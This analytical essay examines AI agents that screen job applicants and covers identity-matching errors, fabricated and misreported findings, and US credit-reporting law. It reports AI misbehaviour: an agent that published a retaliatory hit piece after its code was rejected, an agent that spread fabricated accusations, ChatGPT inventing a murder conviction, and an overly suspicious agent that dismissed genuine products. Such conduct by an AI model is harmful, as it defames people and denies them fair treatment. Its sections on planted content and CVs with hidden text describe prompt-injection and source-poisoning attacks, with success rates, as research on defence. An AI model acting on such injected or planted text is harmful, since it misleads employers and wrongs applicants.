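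More importantly, the people in the test are easier to identify than Ana. A search for a prolific scientist mostly returns pages about that scientist, and a sanctioned person is often the most newsworthy person with that name. Ana has hardly any public record, and she has a namesake in the news. Chernakov and colleagues concede that the agent may merge namesakes or fail to connect pages that use different versions of one person's name. They add that a date of birth or known affiliations help but don't solve the problem. Mistakes can also make people look better than they should. Pages about a blameless namesake would lower a wrongdoer's score, which may be one reason why people on watchlists average less than 0.18.

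Smith and colleagues provide better evidence on matching itself, because human analysts had already judged whether each pair of records matched. One pair describes two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different national ID numbers and fathers, but an older rule-based program scored the match at 0.98 out of 1.

In the published error counts, the rule-based program merged about 62% of the pairs of records that analysts had judged to be different, partly because its operators prefer to catch every possible match and let analysts sort them out. The rate was about 49% for Claude 3 Haiku, 29% for GPT-5 Nano, 6% for GPT-5.2 Pro, 4% for GPT-4o and 3% for Claude Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.5 missed about 8% of true matches, compared with 1% for GPT-4o.

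These rates don't transfer directly to screening. The pairs were hard ones that already looked alike, many concerned companies rather than people, and the records were neatly structured, unlike web pages. Stronger models have also come out since. The gap between models probably does carry over. Two small, cheap models made this mistake roughly ten times as often as the best one, and a vendor that screens thousands of applicants has an obvious reason to use a cheap model.

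Asking a second model is a limited check on whether two records describe the same person. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation researchers, gave Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet 372 borderline pairs of author names, along with journals, paper titles and shared co-authors. The models agreed on only 42% of the pairs. Sonnet judged 154 pairs to be the same person, while Haiku judged 42 to be. Both were highly confident about seven matches, but one of these wrongly merged Jeongheon Kim with Jaeik Kim, two researchers who had worked with the same people. Those shared co-authors misled both models, so their agreement added little evidence.

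An agent on the open web also has to find possible matches before it can compare them, and it can settle on one too early. In one failed run that Liang and colleagues collected, the puzzle asked for the surname of a person who had an economics degree and a spouse born in the United States, among other clues. The model found a snippet from a crossword-solving website about the surname of a South Sudanese person. After another search, it concluded that the results clearly pointed to a man called Ajak, but the correct answer was Chikwe.

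### Linking accounts to people

A screening agent may also try to work out which anonymous accounts belong to an applicant, without a name to compare. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, agents tried to identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News from descriptions without names or other direct identifiers. They named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names they gave were right. They nearly always gave no answer for the remaining users. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the share of names that were right ranged from 72% to 90%.

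All 338 users had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles, so a correct answer always existed, and they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous. Many applicants have no anonymous account at all. The paper gives a formula for how this affects precision, the share of proposed matches that are correct:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)G)

Here π is the share of people who have a true match. For those people, T is the rate of correct answers and F is the rate of wrong ones. G is the rate at which the agent proposes a match for someone who has none. On Hacker News, T was 0.67 and F was 0.07. If a screening agent had the same rates, G was also 0.07, and one applicant in ten had an anonymous account to find, precision would fall from 90% to just under 50%.

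An agent can avoid much of this by answering only when it is very sure. In another experiment, the researchers split Reddit users' histories in two and had models match the halves. Even when only one user in 10,000 had a match, the models could reach 90% precision, but they then found only about 9% of the true matches. A deployer that wants an answer about every applicant may find it hard to accept an agent that usually gives none.

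A false link to an account is also harder to contest than a false link to a news report. Ana can use her date of birth to show that the fraud conviction isn't hers. But if an agent attributes a stranger's anonymous posts to her, she has no document showing that she didn't write them.

### Name matching before AI agents

Background checks had the same problem long before language models. From 2002 the credit bureau TransUnion sold an add-on to its credit reports that compared people with the US Treasury's list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and others under sanctions, the list from which Chernakov and colleagues drew their sanctioned group. The software compared only first and last names. In 2005 it led a car dealer to suspect that Sandra Cortez, a woman in her sixties, was Sandra Cortes Quintero, a woman on the list who was 27 years younger. TransUnion had Cortez's date of birth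 but didn't use it. A federal appeals court ruled against the company in 2010.

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealership in California. His TransUnion report carried an alert that his name matched one on the list, and a salesman refused to sell to him, saying he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the company sent a copy without the alert and mentioned the alert only in a separate letter.

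Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with false alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a person can claim damages in federal court only for concrete harm, even if a company has broken a law that gives people a right to sue. The 1,853 people whose alerts TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue over its failure to follow the reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy that the FCRA requires. The other 6,332 could not, because no business had received their alerts during the period at issue. Only Ramirez could sue over the way TransUnion had told people about the alerts in their files.

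TransUnion argued that the alerts were not literally false, since the names matched. The Court replied that labelling someone a potential terrorist does much the same kind of harm as labelling them a terrorist. A vendor could try a similar defence if its dossier described the fraud conviction only as a "possible match" for Ana.

The distinction between stored and sent reports matters for agents too. If a vendor's agent merges Ana with the other woman but no deployer receives the dossier, she probably has no claim for damages in federal court. If the hospital receives it, she is in much the same position as the 1,853 class members whose reports TransUnion sent out, provided the FCRA covers the dossier. The parties in *Ramirez* could agree on that number because TransUnion's records showed which reports it had sent. If nobody keeps a copy of Ana's dossier, she may be unable to prove what the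 hospital received.

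## False and planted content that an agent can take in

Even if every page the agent uses is about Ana, the nurse who applied, her dossier can still be wrong. How she proves the mistake, and to whom, depends on how it arose.

### Four kinds of error

A page can be false or outdated. If Ana stole nothing, an agent that accurately summarises the anonymous post accusing her of theft passes a false accusation to the hospital. The nine-year-old report of the charge is outdated because a court later dismissed the charge.

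Other mistakes come from the agent itself. It may misreport an accurate page, for instance by reporting the charge in the old article as a conviction. It may also invent a claim with no source, such as a suspension from a hospital where Ana never worked.

| Error | What would reveal it | Whom Ana must persuade |
|---|---|---|
| The page is false | Evidence about the alleged event | The author or website to remove it, or the hospital to disregard it |
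| The page is outdated | A later record, such as the court's dismissal | The vendor or the hospital |
| The agent misreports a sound page | The page side by side with the dossier | Whoever runs the agent |
| The agent invents a claim | A complete reading record with no trace of the claim | Whoever runs the agent, and perhaps the model's developer |

A misreport is the easiest of these to prove, provided Ana has both the article and the dossier. An invented claim is harder, because she has to show that the agent had no source for it. If the dossier cites a page for the suspension, she can show that the page doesn't mention it, but the vendor can answer that the agent read about it elsewhere. Only a complete record of what the agent read would settle that. The newspaper may refuse to change the outdated article because it was correct when published, so Ana is better off sending the dismissal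 to the vendor or the hospital.

Some errors are hard to classify. Suppose the newspaper added a note about the dismissal at the foot of its article, and the agent's software cut off the text before the note. This is a misreport because the page was sound and the dossier misrepresents it, even though the model summarised everything it received. To work out what went wrong, Ana needs both the page and the text that reached the model. She also needs to know which text led to which finding. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research agents link every key claim to its specific evidence, since a log of the agent's actions doesn't show those links. If the reading record listed 60 pages without them, Ana would have to search every page for the source of one sentence.

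### How often agents misreport their sources

In August 2025, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues) tested nine public AI search and research systems on 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. A language model split each answer into statements and judged which of the system's sources supported each one.

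Of the resulting measures, unsupported statements and citation accuracy matter most for a dossier. A statement is unsupported if it is relevant to the question but none of the sources the system listed supports it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose linked page supports the statement.

| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
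| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

At the best system's rate, a dossier with 20 findings would contain two or three that no source supports, though an unsupported finding can still be true. These figures are rough. The judge model's verdicts correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (r = 0.62), and about 15% of the linked pages wouldn't open, so a statement that relied on one of them could count as unsupported.

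The most extreme figures also look doubtful. Perplexity's average answer had about 30 statements and six citations, so at 58% accuracy, three or four of the citations were accurate. But only about seven of the statements were relevant, and on average fewer than one of those had any support. Either nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, or something went wrong in the measurement.

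All these systems have newer versions now, and the questions weren't about private individuals, so the percentages aren't error rates for dossiers. Most of YouChat's citations were accurate, but about three-quarters of its relevant statements had no support. A recruiter who checks a few links and finds them accurate has tested only the statements that have links. If the agent cites the wrong page for a true finding, Ana may conclude that it invented the finding and waste her one dispute on it. The audit judged statements one at a time, so it would miss a dossier that merges two people with the same name.

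Factual documents can also mislead an agent when they answer a different question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote benchmark questions so that the answers changed, then added factual documents that correctly answered the rewritten questions to the material that agents searched for the original ones. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by 17.3 in the worst case. An agent checking whether regulators had ever disciplined Ana could make the same mistake by treating a true report of a complaint against her former clinic as an answer. Checking that the report is genuine wouldn't reveal the mistake.

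### Invented accusations

ChatGPT falsely said that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to kill a third. It also said that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for the murders (Fortune, 2025). The story included some true details, such as the number and gender of his children. Holmen worries that people will think there is "no smoke without fire" (BBC, *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

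In March 2025 he complained to the Norwegian data-protection authority through noyb (2025), which argues that OpenAI broke the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has since taken over as lead regulator. The case was still pending in November 2026, and noyb had logged no update since June 2025.

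heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that ChatGPT no longer tells the story, which noyb attributes to its ability to search the web. Searching should also help a screening agent, since it can look for evidence instead of relying on the model's memory. But a web search only gives the model more to read and doesn't correct the model itself. In an earlier dispute over a person's date of birth, OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the data.

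Web search results can also lead an agent to make a new false accusation. heise online describes how ChatGPT mixed up a journalist with the court cases he had covered for years and presented him as a criminal. Holmen now faces a similar risk because news reports about his complaint put his name beside the word "murder". An agent that misreads them could repeat the accusation and cite a genuine article as its source.

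### Why planted content works

*Planted content* is web content that someone publishes or alters to influence what a reader or an agent concludes about a person. Even a truthful LinkedIn profile counts if Ana wrote it to impress employers. Planted content is harmful when it deceives the reader, either about the facts or about what the page contains.

Some planted content works by prompt injection, which means it contains instructions for the model to follow. A language model receives the deployer's instructions and the text of a web page as one sequence of words. Software can mark where the page begins and ends, and developers train models to prioritize the deployer's instructions. But unlike a person reading a CV, who knows that the applicant has no authority over her, the model still has to judge from context which sentences to obey and which to assess, and it can get this wrong.

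Other planted content contains no instructions. It simply offers false evidence, and the agent uses it because using evidence is its task. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared the two approaches. They took 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, replaced one to three of the ten search results with planted ones, and counted how often agents recommended the product or service that the planted pages promoted. These are the averages for 13 models:

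| Planted content | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 0.3% |
| A misleading search snippet on a neutral page | 1.2% |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% |
| One page that appears to come from an institution | 14.2% |
| Three pages from different kinds of source that agree | 24.8% |
| An apparent authority, plus pages that cite it | 37.2% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked, which suggests that developers have had some success in training models to ignore them. Apparent authority and agreement between sources worked much better. In the agreement test, one planted page succeeded 39% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, while two succeeded 55% of the time and three 77%. Adding copies of the same source made no clear difference, and neither did moving the planted pages up or down the results. Giving weight to agreement between different sources is sensible,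 but these models did so without checking whether the sources were really independent.

### Applicants who hide text in their CVs

A screening agent may read an applicant's CV as well as the web, and the applicant controls what the CV contains. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment-software company hireEZ for text that software can extract but people can't see. Their detector flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%. More than 90% of the hidden text consisted of skills, experience or other qualifications, and the rest was instructions to the model.

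The practice is older than screening by language models. In the dataset that goes back furthest, the detector flagged 0.6% to 0.8% of CVs between 2019 and 2023, probably because applicants were already trying to match keyword searches. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

Zhang and colleagues' estimate could be too high or too low, although they call it a lower bound. In a manual check, about 86% of the flagged CVs contained an attempt at manipulation, which would mean that roughly 280 of the 2,030 flagged CVs were false alarms. The researchers also inspected 100 CVs that two detectors had cleared and found no hidden text. This is weak evidence that the detectors missed few manipulated CVs, because even if 1% of the cleared CVs contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would include none of them more than a third of the time.

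The false alarms create a separate contestability problem. Decorative lettering and leftover watermarks from file conversion triggered some of them, so an honest applicant could get a reputation for cheating because of a template. She could clear this up quickly if the employer showed her the highlighted text, but she has little chance if it rejects her without explanation.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether hidden text changed any hiring decision. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, using 150 pairs of jobs and candidates. Models rated each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if it raised the rating. Success rates varied widely by type of attack. With GPT-4o Mini, text that misstated the job's requirements succeeded 97.5% of the time, invented experience 40% and hidden keywords 6.6%.

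Hidden skills were the most common kind of planted content in the real CVs, so applicants seem to favour one of the weaker methods. Hiding skills may work better in practice than in the experiment, because many employers' systems match keywords before a language model reads anything. Some of the 6.6% may also be noise, because a model can rate the same unaltered CV differently from one run to the next.

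Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded about 95% of the time at its lowest setting for reasoning before it answers, and about 21% at its highest. A vendor has a financial reason to pick a lower setting, just as it has one to pick a weaker model for identity matching.

Defences also helped, but they led the model to reject more honest applicants. Mu and colleagues tried a warning in the prompt, extra training to recognise foreign instructions, and both together. The combination reduced the average attack success rate from about 42% to 16%. It also reduced the share of unaltered CVs that the model accepted from 46.2% to 26.8%, so about four in ten candidates who would have passed no longer did. It is unclear whether they deserved to pass, because the original decisions are a poor standard of correctness. When three of the models rated the same 463 unaltered pairs, one accepted 80% of the candidates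 and another 20%. An applicant rejected because of such a defence will probably never find out.

Another approach is to keep the CV's text separate from the instructions. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports that this stopped every attack on 104 synthetic documents, while filtering alone let 16.7% of attacks succeed. But the separation result is close to circular, because Barach tested it on a simulated screener that he programmed to look for commands only outside the section reserved for the CV. A real model reads both sections and may follow commands in either.

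When such an attack succeeds, the victim is usually another applicant. If a rival gets the nursing job through qualifications hidden in a CV, Ana's own dossier may be accurate. She could inspect every page without finding a reason for her rejection, and she has no right to see her rival's CV.

### Enemies and businesses that plant web pages

Someone with a grudge against Ana can publish accusations under a false name. A single anonymous post looks weak, but the experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that an agent may give an accusation much more weight if it also appears in what look like a local news item and a professional's blog. The hospital would then see what appear to be three sources confirming a theft.

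A business can distort a dossier without having any interest in the applicant. For example, a company that sells worthless nursing certificates might publish several favourable reviews that seem independent, which would make a candidate who holds one of the certificates look better than Ana. Companies already tailor pages so that AI systems will use them in their answers, which is called generative engine optimisation. Low-quality sites also appear in search results without any campaign behind them. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that 4.3% of 8,933 top-ranked results came from content farms or similar sites. Content farms publish shallow articles mainly to carry advertising. If one rewrote the old story about Ana and left out that the charge was dismissed, the outdated charge would appear to have a second source.

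Dong and colleagues also added a single unreliable website to the genuine search results for each of 300 questions and tested 17 models. GPT-4.1 Mini gave an unsafe answer 90.5% of the time when the software ran one fixed search, 77.8% when the model could decide what to search for, and 57.4% in a deep-research setup. The safest combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with control over its own searches, gave unsafe answers 4.6% of the time. False information was generally more dangerous than injected instructions. With one fixed search, it led to unsafe answers 72.9% of the time on average, compared with 55.3% for injected instructions.

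These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary searches, because the researchers kept only questions on which their planted page had already misled a small model. They are also higher than in Chen and colleagues' later experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product and the worst model did so 31.4% of the time. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but the two experiments also used different tests and standards for success.

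Neither experiment involved research on people, and for Ana the risk could well be greater. Both sets of researchers made sure the agent received the planted page, whereas a real attacker has to get it into the search results. For a popular product, that means outranking thousands of established sites, but for a nurse with hardly any public record, almost any page with her name and town may reach the first ten results. Dong and colleagues also found that agents were easier to mislead when they received fewer search results, and there may be few pages about Ana to find.

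Even a model that did well in the tests may be less safe for Ana. GPT-5.4 Mini recommended the planted product only 0.8% of the time, but it searched little, and Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT models relied on information from their training. That training can include which antivirus programs are reputable but nothing similar about Ana, so a model researching her has to rely on what it finds.

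Warning the agent about unreliable sources barely helped in the tests by Dong and colleagues, although the same model could often spot a bad website when asked to do only that. Using a model to filter the results before the agent read them cut the success rate by roughly half. Forcing GPT-4.1 Mini to search nine times instead of three lowered the rate from about 50% to 37%. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a more detailed warning cut it from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

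An agent can also make errors by being too suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every planted page in the main experiment, but in a separate test without planted pages it dismissed a real software product, or a real way of extending it, in eight of ten cases. A screening agent might similarly discard a genuine reference from a small clinic because it didn't recognise the clinic's name. An agent can also reject a planted accusation and still be influenced by it. Chen and colleagues found that in 15% of the cases where the most effective type of attack failed, the answer had still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim. In Ana's case, the agent could reject the theft accusation but still describe her as "controversial" in its dossier.

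### The maintainer and the AI agent

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The agent wrote it in response to Shambaugh closing its request to add a small speed improvement to the library's code. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners to learn on. In the post, the agent accused him of discriminating against AI and belittled his own work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI agent wrote and published hit piece*.

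A day later the post was on the first page of Google results for Shambaugh's name, he told WTOP (*Are you ready for AI to defame you online*, 2026). He found the post funny, but he worried about what would happen when he next applied for a job and someone in human resources asked ChatGPT to check him. In a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), he wrote that he hoped a human who found the post would ask him about it or click through to the original discussion, but he was less sure what another agent would do.

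The technology news site Ars Technica soon covered the story and attributed quotes to him that he had never written. He guesses that the journalists asked a chatbot to collect quotes from his blog, which blocks AI tools, and that it made them up when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes. For a short time, though, they were on a reputable site, where any agent could have found them and treated them as evidence.

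Because Shambaugh's blog blocks AI tools, an agent researching him could read the attack on him but not his reply. He had set up the block to stop these tools from copying his writing, and when he tried to remove it after the attack, he couldn't work out how. Many people who block AI tools may not realise that they are also keeping their side of a story from a future employer's agent.

It was also unclear at first whom Shambaugh could ask for a correction. The agent's operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous, and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator apologised and denied having commissioned the post or read it before publication. Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether a person prompted the attack, because either way one person with a hundred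 agents could do the same to thousands of people.

An experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) shows how an agent could spread a false accusation. A researcher impersonated an agent's owner and gave it invented accusations about a named person. The agent emailed them to its entire mailing list and tried to publish them on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If other agents rewrote and republished such a message, the accusations would soon seem to come from several separate sources, which search agents find persuasive.

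Shambaugh's fear about hiring remains hypothetical. He is also in a better position than most people, because his case drew so much coverage that an agent searching his name should now find an explanation along with the attack. An anonymous post attacking Ana would get no such coverage, so an agent might find the attack without any explanation.

### Are human readers any better?

People fall for false pages too, as the matplotlib case suggests. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. False content also misled journalists at Ars Technica and the organisers who cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert. None of the experiments on planted pages gave human readers the same task, so they can't show that agents are easier to fool than people.

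The reply is convincing for openly published false accusations. But Shambaugh noticed that commenters generally sided with the agent if they had followed a link straight to its blog, but not if they had read his account or the full discussion. What they had read seems to have mattered more than how clever they were. An agent could do better here than a busy recruiter, because it can easily open the original discussion for every applicant. A hospital that uses an agent should make sure it does this.

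The comparison fails for other kinds of error. Text hidden from human readers can still influence software. A recruiter may misremember an article, but she is unlikely to invent a murder conviction with a prison sentence and the ages of the victims. People also make different mistakes, so if ten recruiters read the anonymous post about Ana, some would probably ignore it. But ten hospitals that use the same agent may all receive the same accusation in the same confidently worded summary, and Ana would have to persuade each of them separately.

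## When an agent's findings count as a consumer report in US law

If ten hospitals receive the same false dossier, Ana's best hope is to get the vendor to correct it. The FCRA could help her, because it requires the businesses it covers to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, show people their files and investigate disputes. But it applies only if the dossier is a *consumer report* and the vendor is a *consumer reporting agency*.

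### The two definitions

Both definitions are in the U.S. Code's *§1681a. Definitions; rules of construction*, and together they have seven elements. The first three in the table describe the report, and the other four describe the business that supplies it. The last column assumes that the hospital buys Ana's dossier from a vendor that sells dossiers for use in hiring.

| Element | What the Act requires | Ana's dossier |
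|---|---|---|
| Communication | A "written, oral, or other communication of any information" | The vendor sends the hospital a dossier |
| Subject matter | It bears on credit standing, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living | A fraud conviction bears on character |
| Eligibility purpose | Someone uses it, expects its use or collected it, at least partly, to help decide eligibility for credit, insurance, employment or another purpose the Act permits | The hospital is deciding whether to employ her |
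| Fees | The business works for money or dues, or as a nonprofit cooperative | The hospital pays the vendor |
| Regular practice | It does this work regularly | The vendor screens applicants every day |
| Assembling or evaluating | It gathers or assesses information on consumers | The agent collects four pages and scores them |
| Supply to third parties | It does so in order to furnish consumer reports to others | The hospital is a separate organisation |

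Several of these elements are easy to meet. Even a bare risk score is a communication. The subject matter covers most of what an agent would write about a person. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) describes a hiring platform that allegedly labels applicants "team player" or "introvert", which sound like personal characteristics. Ana's job, flat and car loan all qualify. The loan is personal credit, and the Act's permitted purposes include transactions that the consumer starts, such as applying to rent a home.

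Companies often dispute the purpose element. Joseph Cross applied to volunteer at two events at his daughters' school in Minnesota, and a background-check company reported that he faced a felony charge, though he had been acquitted in 2022. Cross gave the school the court records, but the company repeated the mistake on his next two applications. When he sued, the company argued that volunteering is not employment. In *Cross v. Corporate Security Solutions, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let his FCRA claim proceed. Actual use, expected use or the reason for collection is each enough to satisfy the purpose element. Cross had alleged that the company collected its data to sell to employers, so it didn't matter what the school did with the report. The same rule would help Ana if she couldn't prove how the hospital used her dossier.

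The two definitions are circular because a consumer report has to come from a consumer reporting agency, which is a business that assembles information in order to supply consumer reports. Courts therefore ask why the business collected the information and what it knew about how customers would use it. A credit bureau's involvement doesn't by itself make a report a consumer report. In 2020 a federal judge in California dismissed a Tesla customer's claim over a report from Experian because he hadn't adequately shown that it was a consumer report, according to Mealey's *Fair Credit Reporting Act Suit Over Tesla, Experian 'Mosaic Score' Use Dismissed* (2020). The retailer Foot Locker won a similar case over an E-Verify check, which confirms a worker's immigration status, even though the vendor belonged to the credit bureau Equifax, according to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon.

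### First-hand information

The Act's definition of a consumer report excludes a report containing information "solely as to transactions or experiences" between the consumer and whoever makes the report. If Ana's former clinic tells the hospital that she often missed shifts, it is describing its own experience of her, so its reference is not a consumer report. A vendor that has never dealt with Ana has no such experience to describe, so this exclusion does not cover its report. Because of the word "solely", including even one news story from elsewhere would take a report outside the exclusion.

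The court in *Sweet v. LinkedIn* read the exclusion broadly. LinkedIn let paying subscribers, many of them employers, search for people who had worked at the same companies as an applicant, so that they could ask those people about her. Job seekers sued, claiming that the search results were consumer reports. In April 2015 Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal ruled for LinkedIn on four grounds, according to the law firm Allen Matkins. One was that the exclusion covered users' work histories because users had given them to LinkedIn themselves. He also reasoned that LinkedIn gathered the histories to help its users share information, and that the searches helped employers find references rather than judge anyone's eligibility.

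A screening agent is different in all these respects. Ana didn't give the vendor the report of the fraud conviction or the anonymous post. The vendor collects them so that the hospital can judge her. Even her own LinkedIn profile would be second-hand in the vendor's dossier, because she gave it to LinkedIn, not to the vendor.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* may be the first lawsuit to argue that an AI hiring tool breaks the FCRA, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. Eightfold provides hiring software to large employers. Erin Kistler, who has worked in product and project management for about 19 years, applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through a web address containing Eightfold's name and got no interview. Sruti Bhaumik applied to Microsoft and received an automated rejection two days later.

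On 20 January 2026 Kistler and Bhaumik (2026) filed their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* in a California court. They allege that Eightfold combines an applicant's CV with several other kinds of data:

- professional information from public sources such as LinkedIn, GitHub, Stack Overflow and blogs;
- the employer's own records;
- data about other workers and applicants;
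- the software's inferences about the applicant's personality and future career.

The plaintiffs cite Eightfold's own privacy policy as evidence for their allegations about the three named websites. They also allege that the company gathered their social-media profiles, location data and browsing activity, but only "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

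The plaintiffs say Eightfold uses this data to calculate a Match Score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, which ranks applicants by their "likelihood of success". Employers typically look only at applicants near the top. Neither woman received a summary of her rights, a separate notice that the employer would obtain a consumer report, or a copy of the report that she could dispute before she was rejected. They also allege that Eightfold failed to make employers certify that they would provide these things. The complaint doesn't identify a specific error in either woman's profile, and neither has seen hers.

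Eightfold replies that it is a software company. In April it argued that the FCRA doesn't apply to software that analyses information from consumers for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July it added that it doesn't compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). It says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers" (quoted in Epstein Becker Green, *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, 2026).

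That is hard to reconcile with the privacy policy as the plaintiffs describe it, but the judge doesn't have to resolve the conflict yet. On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. If Kistler and Bhaumik defeat the motion, they will still have to prove what Eightfold collected.

Eightfold moved the case to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled by early September, according to Epstein Becker Green. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the question as open on 1 October.

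Eightfold could argue that the exclusion for first-hand information applies because applicants enter their details on its own web pages, much as LinkedIn's users did. This looks like one of its weaker arguments, because a score that also depends on data about other people isn't based "solely" on dealings with the applicant. The argument that employers, not Eightfold, assemble and evaluate the information is stronger.

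A win for Eightfold might not help the vendor that screened Ana. The judge could accept that Eightfold only processes data from candidates and customers, and rule for it on that basis without deciding anything about companies that search the open web and sell what they find.

### The withdrawn circular

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the plaintiffs' side of this question before they sued. In *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024), a guidance document known as a circular, it said that employers could not use dossiers and scores from third parties without following the FCRA, though it said only that the Act "often" governs such material.

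Kistler and Bhaumik quote two passages in which the CFPB describes what could count as assembling or evaluating. A company could be doing so if it collected data on consumers to train an algorithm that scores workers, or if its scores used data from anyone other than the employer receiving them, including public sources and other employers. A vendor whose agent reads news sites and forums would easily meet the second test.

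The Trump administration rescinded the circular in May 2025, according to FindLaw. The rescission didn't change the Act, as Epstein Becker Green point out, because only Congress can amend a statute. The circular was one agency's interpretation, and even if it had stayed in force, a judge would have had to interpret the Act independently, because courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws after the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024.

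The withdrawal does matter for damages. People who can't prove a financial loss can still claim between $100 and $1,000 under the Act, but only if the company broke it wilfully. The Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that a company with a reasonable but mistaken reading of the Act has not broken it wilfully. Kistler and Bhaumik cite the circular as evidence that Eightfold knew its reading of the Act was wrong. But the applications they give dates for, from July and December 2025, all came after the withdrawal, so Eightfold can argue that the government no longer endorsed their reading by then.

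### Vendors and software companies

The clearest case for coverage is a vendor that researches Ana with its own agent and sells the hospital a dossier. In a close precedent from 2011, FTC staff investigated Social Intelligence, a company that searched applicants' social media for employers, and treated it as a consumer reporting agency. Having an AI agent do the searching shouldn't change that, since the definition doesn't depend on who or what does the work.

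The case is harder when the hospital runs the software itself. Suppose the hospital licenses an agent from a vendor, types in Ana's details and chooses the questions. The vendor wrote the software but never decided to look into Ana.

The best precedent for the vendor is *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). A couple tried to refinance their home, and Fannie Mae's underwriting software wrongly indicated that they had been through a foreclosure. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency because it had licensed the software to lenders, and the lenders assembled and evaluated the information when they used it. The decision binds the judge in *Kistler*.

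In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, Polenberg (2026) makes the same distinction between a tool and its operator. He says courts should ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system, including what data went in and how long the results were kept. These are sensible questions, but the answers don't all favour software companies. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can use it to evaluate other people for unrelated jobs. A company that does this has a file of its own, whereas a lender using Fannie Mae's software mostly supplied the facts of one loan.

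Polenberg also argues that AI tools only respond to prompts, so the developer doesn't choose whom to assess. This is less persuasive, because ordinary background-check companies don't choose whom they report on either. The company in *Cross*, for example, reported on Joseph Cross because a school ordered a check on him.

Manatal, a recruitment platform that builds social-media profiles of applicants from within the employer's account, is a borderline case. It resembles the software in *Zabriskie* if it runs a new search each time on the recruiter's instructions, but looks more like a vendor selling reports if it draws on profiles it has already compiled.

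### When the deployer does the searching

If the hospital builds its own agent, the FCRA almost certainly doesn't cover the result, because the hospital assembles and evaluates information about Ana for itself, not for a third party. The Act requires that the information come from a consumer reporting agency. Bussing leaves out this requirement in *Why the Eightfold lawsuit matters and doesn't*, which says too broadly that the Act applies to "pretty much all kinds of data collection about a person for employment decisions".

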